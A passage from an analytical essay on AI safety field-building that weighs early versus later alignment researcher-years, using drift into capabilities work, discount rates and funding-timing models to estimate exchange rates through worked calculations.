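Marks gave the fullest defence of the alignment researchers, arguing that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any alignment method that works will also help companies sell their models. Condemning research for that side effect would rule out nearly all successful alignment work. Marks also thinks researchers were right to try RLHF before more complicated methods such as debate, because otherwise they could not tell whether debate added anything.

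Things could also have gone worse. Marks argues that current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't try to. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it, and they can help with investigations that have no simple measure of success. Marks attributes much of this to companies having built AI from language models. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of them were luck.

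Other readers questioned whether companies needed the help. A company has to make a model reasonably well behaved before it can sell it, so it will eventually assign people to fix the obvious faults, whether or not it cares about catastrophic risk. If safety researchers fix those faults first, the next model may arrive sooner, and the company's other staff can work on something else. Marks accepts that capabilities staff could often do this work, but thinks safety researchers need experience with real products, partly so that companies can adopt new safeguards quickly.

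Some researchers have tried to keep their results out of capabilities work by not publishing them. OpenAI apparently held back Amodei's influential paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, for about six months. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, but published none of them and continued its theoretical work. Kulveit says that researchers get almost no credit for such restraint, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Someone who persuaded another group not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, doubts that it made much difference, since other people were likely to discover such a simple method anyway.

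### Founders who worry about AI

Safety-motivated founders can do more harm than people who join an existing AI company, and perhaps more good. Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of advanced AI before co-founding DeepMind. Concern about those dangers also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. One critic of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that if the movement's past recruitment gets the blame for all three companies, its record so far is probably strongly negative.

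Habryka replied that the benefits then have to be counted just as broadly. Without the movement, there would be no group known for having worried about AI for many years, and far fewer people to consult about what to do. The Coefficient Giving staff member who wrote the original article agreed, and guessed that without the movement, the world would have reached dangerous AI a little later but much less prepared.

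There is some evidence that people inside the companies made a difference. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that, from 2018, the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument, and the arrival of researchers such as Irving helped. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT but did not release it for fear of speeding up a race. Anthropic also paid for early interpretability research that Ngo admires.

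But Ngo says Anthropic now justifies racing by pointing to a problem that Amodei helped create at OpenAI. Another participant in the discussion thought the company's goals had shifted from having safety-minded people in the room to having them win. A third guessed that 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities, and thought that if safety-minded people had refused to do that work, alignment would have been further along by the time AI reached today's level.

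Suppose such a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of them working on safety. If none of the 1,000 would otherwise have worked on AI, the company does more good than harm only if h is below one ninth. But if 800 of the 900 capabilities staff would have worked for its rivals, it adds just 100 capabilities researchers, and h can be as high as one. That limit falls to a half if 50 of the safety staff would have done safety research elsewhere. These limits leave out the company's effect on its rivals, who may copy its safeguards or spend more to keep up.

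Comparisons also depend on which alternative history is considered. One reader found it implausible that alignment would be more advanced today, at the same level of AI, if the safety movement had never existed, but thought it might well be if the movement had existed and its members had stayed out of capabilities work. Someone deciding how much credit an early recruiter deserves needs the first comparison, while the second is more useful for deciding what to do now.

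Ngo doesn't estimate h, and says he cannot reliably judge whether faster progress has been bad for the world. He mainly objects that people who produce the opposite of what they intended, and are not held to account, should not have so much power. Marks replies that acceleration has to be weighed against what the research achieved. Ngo's history is good evidence that alignment researchers were closely involved in building the first successful chatbots, but it cannot show that the harm outweighed the good.

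### Early and recent drift

In the model with 10,000 capabilities researchers, an extra year of capabilities work has the same effect whenever someone does it. Researchers who moved into capabilities work early could do more harm than the model implies because they could change what everybody else worked on. When Irving moved to DeepMind, few people there were working on language, and his arguments helped to redirect the company. Someone who leaves a fellowship today for a team of hundreds probably does work that another applicant would have done nearly as well.

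Suppose ten people spend three years on an early project that brings powerful AI forward by six months. If 1,000 people would have worked on safety during those months, the project eliminates 500 safety researcher-years, or about 17 for each of the 30 researcher-years spent on it, so h is 17 instead of 0.1. If 10% of researcher-years drift, the sign reverses at an h of 9, which the project would reach if it brought powerful AI forward by a little over three months.

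With the same drift rate, a field can therefore do net harm at one date and net good at another. In a field of 30 people, a 10% rate means three people in capabilities work. If h is 17, they do 51 units of harm a year and the other 27 do 27 units of good. In a field of 1,000 with h at 0.1, the 100 who drift do 10 units of harm and the other 900 do 900 units of good. An early researcher may deserve less credit for ten recruits than a recent one, even if early recruits were no more likely to drift.

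But the figure of 17 leaves out any safety research that the project encouraged. ChatGPT showed many people what AI could do, and Yoshua Bengio turned to AI safety within months of its release. If a product like this adds 100 people to a safety field of 1,000 for five years, the field gains 500 researcher-years, which cancels the loss from arriving six months sooner. The gain is smaller if some of those people would have joined anyway.

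Early drift also mattered only if it changed something that others would not soon have changed anyway. Most early recruits who took jobs at AI companies never changed a company's direction, so it would be wrong to apply an h of 17 to all of them. The few who did were unusual partly because they took AGI seriously when most of their colleagues didn't. As Ngo remembers it, a safety researcher who told DeepMind colleagues in 2019 that AGI might be six years away persuaded almost nobody. Few people in the industry today would hold a view so different from their colleagues', so a recent recruit has less chance of changing a company's direction by arguing for one.

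Researchers who have recently drifted into capabilities work can still start companies. In 2025, former staff of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all human work. Donors concerned about AI risk had supported Epoch, but it studied trends in AI and did little alignment research, so whether this counts as drift depends on how broadly one defines safety work. Mechanize entered a much more crowded industry than OpenAI did in 2015, so it is less likely to change the overall pace of AI progress.

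Recent results can matter more than recent job changes if they remove an obstacle holding back the whole industry. Ngo's examples are methods for judging AI on tasks with no checkable answer, and attempts to automate alignment research. Both could also help companies automate capabilities research. If 30 researcher-years of such work brought powerful AI forward by six months, h would again be 17, regardless of how many people the industry employed.

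## Combining the effects into one exchange rate

Drift, training, crowding and better tools all change what a later researcher-year is worth, so an exchange rate has to combine them. A few people have tried something similar in published models, usually to help funders decide when to spend.

### Discounting later research

The Center for AI Safety's models in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) use the quality-adjusted research year as their unit. This is a year of full-time work done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability for the field, at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them.

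The models count some work for more than other work. For example, a professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. The models multiply weights for a person's role, ability, topic, productivity, date of work and chance of staying in AI research, then add up the result over a career.

In one example, the Center imagines funding a scientist ten times as able as average for a year, on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness. These factors multiply to 100, and small deductions for productivity and delay reduce that to 84. Funding an equally able doctoral student on the same topic for five years yields 8.7. Most of this difference comes from assumptions about how much students produce, and little of it comes from when the work is done.

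The date matters more over longer periods. At the Center's discount of 20% a year, one researcher-year now is worth about six worked eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. The rate can also change which programme looks best. A university group that includes doctoral students, who will produce research soon, is the best student programme at a very high discount rate but ties for last at a very low one.

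The Center also considers a discount of 30% a year plausible, especially if powerful AI is near. But part of its discount accounts for field growth, so anyone who counts recruits separately has to remove that part.

Suppose an early year is worth six later ones, and five of those six come from people it drew into the field. Someone who values the early year at six and then adds its five recruits counts those recruits twice and gets 11 instead of six. Dividing the five recruits by the exchange rate of six gives a net multiplier of 0.8, which is too low if each recruit's year is worth as much as the early research itself, because the multiplier should then be five. If field growth accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points in the annual rate, the remaining 5% a year makes one year now worth only 1.5 years eight years from now. Part of that 5% may reflect crowding, which would then also need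 to be separated out.

Some organisations have implied an even steeper discount. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked leaders in the effective altruism movement to consider a recent good hire and say how many years later two equally able people could appear and still be worth as much as that one hire. The median of 24 answers was two years. At that rate, the value of a hire falls by 29% for each year of delay, and one person now is worth as much as 16 in eight years' time.

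These answers are weak evidence about alignment research. The organisations included animal charities as well as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. A few people misread the question and placed little value on the second hire because they needed only one person with those skills. 80,000 Hours suggested that some leaders may have counted the people a new employee would later recruit or manage, which would again count recruits twice. It advised readers not to put much weight on the figures.

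### A model of when to spend money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, went further than a fixed discount rate. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns interest. If R is the stock of useful research and x is the year's spending on it, then

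yearly change in R = x^η × R^α − 0.03 × R

The exponent η represents diminishing returns. Cook set it at 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Spreading a sum over ten years therefore buys five times as much research as spending it all in one year, ignoring interest and losses. The last term reduces the value of existing research by about 3% a year, as research becomes irrelevant or people forget it.

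That 3% annual loss may be too low. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Over 28 years, this implies a loss of 4% to 15% a year. At 3%, research from 2015 would have kept about three quarters of its value by 2025, but at 15% it would have kept only a fifth.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of that preparedness. Extra preparation helps little when success is very unlikely or nearly certain, and helps most in between. If p is the current chance of success, an extra unit of preparation raises it by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.09 when p is 10% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so the extra unit is nearly three times as valuable at 50%.

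An S-shaped returns curve weakens one argument for early work. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, extra research is always worth most in scenarios where people will have done the least, which favours preparing for an early deadline. But if returns are S-shaped, a field with almost no chance of being ready for an early deadline might do better to prepare for a later one.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend faster. For a median AGI date of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best plan was to spend about 12% of the money each year until 2030, compared with actual spending of at most 3%. Across nine combinations of date and difficulty, the best plan did between 2% and 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year, so even large changes in the schedule had a fairly modest effect.

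The exponent α determines whether existing research makes further research cheaper or more expensive. It could be positive in a field that has learned to split its problems into parts for many people to work on, and negative in one where progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook and Corlouer set α at zero by default, then tried 0.5 for highly parallel research and −0.5 for highly serial research. In both cases, the best plan was to spend faster. They found the result for serial research more surprising and said they would look into it.

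No step in their model takes a minimum number of years, so their serial research differs from the kind Soares had in mind. A funder who starts late can always buy more progress by spending more, though at an increasingly high price. The result therefore doesn't measure the loss from starting late if some work takes 25 years.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook sometimes spent only five minutes thinking about one. One reader, who had modelled the same question, thought the approach largely right but found mistakes that made the numbers unreliable. For instance, the value of last-minute spending depended on whether money was in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error did not affect the main results, which assumed no last-minute spending.

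Another problem is that Cook estimated the money's growth, about 20% a year, from the wealth of the movement's donors. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the model came out. Without his wealth, growth since 2015 would have been about a third as fast. Slower growth lowers the model's best spending rate, but that rate stayed above funders' actual rate.

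The main difficulty for researcher-years is that they can't be saved, whereas a funder can save a dollar from 2015 and spend it in 2030. Cook and Corlouer also left out research that the funder doesn't pay for, which they considered the model's biggest weakness. They assumed that spending on safety doesn't affect when AGI arrives, which rules out drift.

A second version of the model suits people somewhat better. In it, the funder has a growing stock of people, skills and trust, and can use some of it up on direct work that soon loses its value. The best plan uses little of the stock at first, at most about 3% a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or later, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. This agrees with Ord's advice to build capacity early. But the plan also puts the most direct work after the most likely date for AGI, because the stock is still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling.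 One reader found this odd enough to wonder whether it counted against the model.

### People and money on different timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats direct work and funding separately. It compares how much good extra effort would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For preventing an AI takeover, it concludes that both direct work and funding probably matter most if automation is two to ten years away, with direct work doing the most good towards the short end of that range and funding towards the long end.

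If automation comes soon, few people will have worked on the risk, and those who already understand it can start at once. Money is harder to use quickly because new organisations need time to hire and train people. A funder with ten years can build up those organisations and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of controllable AI systems to do research.

Two Forethought researchers also estimated how good the future would be if nobody lost control of AI. Both put its value 30 to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because they thought a few people were less likely to seize power in 2035. Leaving aside how likely each date is, by their reasoning someone should prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50% more for that date than for 2035. They thought experienced researchers could plausibly do this, but were less convinced that funders could.

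Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its researchers said they could easily have reached the opposite order on another day. The note also compares dates for powerful AI, whereas an exchange rate compares dates of work. But it gives a good reason not to apply a funder's discount rate to researchers, because a dollar and a researcher-year can gain or lose value at different speeds even when both go towards the same problem.

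### A worked calculation

None of these models gives the net multiplier for an early alignment researcher, but a simple product can show how the effects fit together. Suppose someone credits one early year with ten later ones. The weights below are illustrations, not measurements:

- 0.7 because later researchers have less training or ability on average;
- 0.3 because more people are working on the same problems;
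- 1.5 because later researchers have better tools.

If all ten years go into safety work, their value is

10 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.15

where one unit is the direct research from one early year. Each later year is worth 0.315 units, so the exchange rate is 3.2.

Now let a share d of the later years drift into capabilities work, each doing h times as much harm as a later year of safety work does good. The net multiplier becomes

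3.15 × (1 − d − d × h)

With 10% drift and h at 5, this is 3.15 × 0.4, or 1.26. The ten credited years are together worth little more than one early year, so it takes about eight later years to match one early year. If h is 10, the result is 3.15 × (−0.1), or about −0.3. The early researcher's recruits then do slight net harm, and no number of similar recruits could match one early year.

For typical capabilities researchers, MATS's estimates put h at about 0.1 to 0.2, far below either figure. At 0.1, the net multiplier is 2.8. An h of 5 or 10 makes sense only as an average that includes a few people who do enormous harm. If nine out of ten drifting years have an h of 0.1 and the tenth has 17, the average h is 1.8 and the net multiplier is 2.3.

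### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were, with 10% drift and h at 5.

| Input | Value used above | Range | Net multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited years | 10 | 5 to 20 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| Training and ability | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Crowding | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.4 to 4.2 |
| Knowledge and tools | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | 0.8 to 5.0 |
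| Share that drifts | 10% | 4% to 12% | 2.4 to 0.9 |
| Harm from drift (h) | 5 | 0.1 to 17 | 2.8 to −2.5 |

Within these ranges, only the harm from drift changes the multiplier's sign. At 10% drift, the threshold for h is still 9, regardless of how good the recruits' training is or how crowded their problems are. Someone confident that h is small can therefore rule out a negative multiplier without settling anything else.

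Crowding and knowledge have the largest effect on the size of a positive result. A crowding weight of 0.1 fits a field that has grown a hundredfold if output rises with the square root of headcount, and a weight of 1 fits newcomers who start work on a neglected problem. A knowledge weight of 1.5 accounts only for greater output per year. The weight rises to 6 if later research is also four times as likely to apply to the AI that eventually matters, as in the earlier comparison of 2015 and 2025. The quality of entrants changes the answer by a factor of only two, although it gets a lot of attention in arguments about recruitment.

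With training, crowding and knowledge all at the bottom of their ranges, a later year of safety work is worth a twentieth of an early one. With all three at the top, it is worth six early ones. If the errors are independent, this 120-fold range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the weights are unlikely to all be too low or too high together. If each range is also equally likely to contain its true value, and errors are symmetrical in percentage terms, the combined range is about 20-fold, from 0.12 to 2.5 early years. So we can't tell from this calculation whether later safety work is worth less than early work, even before adding drift.

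### When later years are worth more

Ord's argument from nearsightedness gives the clearest case in which they are. Suppose an early researcher spent 2015 on a kind of AI that nobody went on to build, but a talk they gave persuaded several people to join the field. By 2025 those people have worked ten researcher-years on a neglected problem in current language models. Their training is still worse, so that weight stays at 0.7. But crowding no longer reduces the value of their work, and better tools and better aim together give a weight of six:

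10 × 0.7 × 1 × 6 = 42

With 10% drift and h at 0.1, the net multiplier is 37, so the apparent multiplier of ten was much too low. One early year is worth about a quarter of a later one. If AI assistants doubled the recruits' output without affecting h, the multiplier would also double.

A net multiplier of this kind is large partly because it comes from dividing by a small number, so it doesn't mean that the early research was good. The early year's own research was worth little because it was badly aimed, and almost any useful work looks valuable beside it. If the early researcher had studied the right kind of AI, and the research had the same four-in-five chance of applying, the knowledge weight would be 1.5 again and the multiplier would be about nine.

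### Weights that affect one another

Multiplying the weights treats them as independent, but some share causes. If a field has too many newcomers for its mentors, the newcomers will get worse training and may also choose the popular topics that existing mentors know, which lowers the weights for both training and crowding. Someone who opens a neglected problem avoids crowding but may have no expert to learn from, so the crowding weight rises while the training weight may fall.

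Crowding can also change the relative harm from drift. With h at 5, a year of capabilities work does as much harm as five later safety years do good, or about 1.6 units. Suppose crowding in safety is twice as severe as assumed, which halves its weight to 0.15, while a capabilities researcher still does 1.6 units of harm. Each safety year then does half as much good, so h rises to 10 and the net multiplier falls from 1.26 to −0.16. Halving the weight while keeping h at 5 would give 0.63. This assumes that capabilities work isn't also getting more crowded, in which case its harm may fall too.

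Better tools raise a similar problem. AI agents that help safety researchers run experiments also help capabilities researchers, perhaps more, since capabilities results are often easier to check. A higher weight for tools could therefore come with a higher h.

### One researcher and a whole generation

Crowding also makes an extra researcher-year worth less than the average one. Suppose a field's output is the square root of its headcount, and 30 early researchers together recruited everyone in a later field of 900. The field produces 30 units a year. But adding one more person would raise output by only a sixtieth of a unit, so valuing all 900 people at that rate gives 15 units.

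Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If one early researcher had recruited nobody, the field would have lost a few people, and the marginal value would describe that loss well. If none of the 30 had recruited anybody, the field would have lost all 30 units. An estimate of what the early generation achieved together therefore shouldn't weight every later year by its marginal value, as the product above does. Nor does an early researcher's share based on the average measure what the field would have lost without that researcher.

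### Influence on every later year

The largest omission is the early researcher's effect on the field's direction, which applies to all later researcher-years, including those of people they never met. Suppose the field later spends 2,000 researcher-years on safety, each worth 0.315 units, for a total of 630. If the early researcher's influence makes all of that work 0.2% more valuable, it adds 1.26 units, as much as the ten recruits contribute when h is 5, and a 1% improvement adds 6.3 units.

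Better tools are partly a result of this kind of influence. If the tools weight would have been 1 instead of 1.5 without the field's first 200 researcher-years, those years added 210 of the 630 units, or about one unit per year worked. That doubles the value of an average early year, so matching it takes 6.5 later safety years instead of 3.2.

Influence counts toward the value of the early year, so it can lower the net multiplier while raising the researcher's total achievement. For example, with ten recruits and h at 5, an early year without influence contributes one unit of direct research and 1.26 units through recruits, for a total of 2.26. If it also makes all later safety work 1% more valuable, the year itself is worth 7.3 units. The total rises to 8.6, but the net multiplier for the ten recruits is only 0.17.

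Influence can just as easily be harmful. If the same year made all later safety work 1% less valuable, perhaps by locking the field into a poor agenda, the total would be about −4 units, despite useful research and ten recruits. Without its recruits, the early year would be worth −5.3 units, and dividing by a negative number gives a meaningless exchange rate. In such cases, it is safer to add up the direct research, the recruits' work and the influence separately, each with its own sign.
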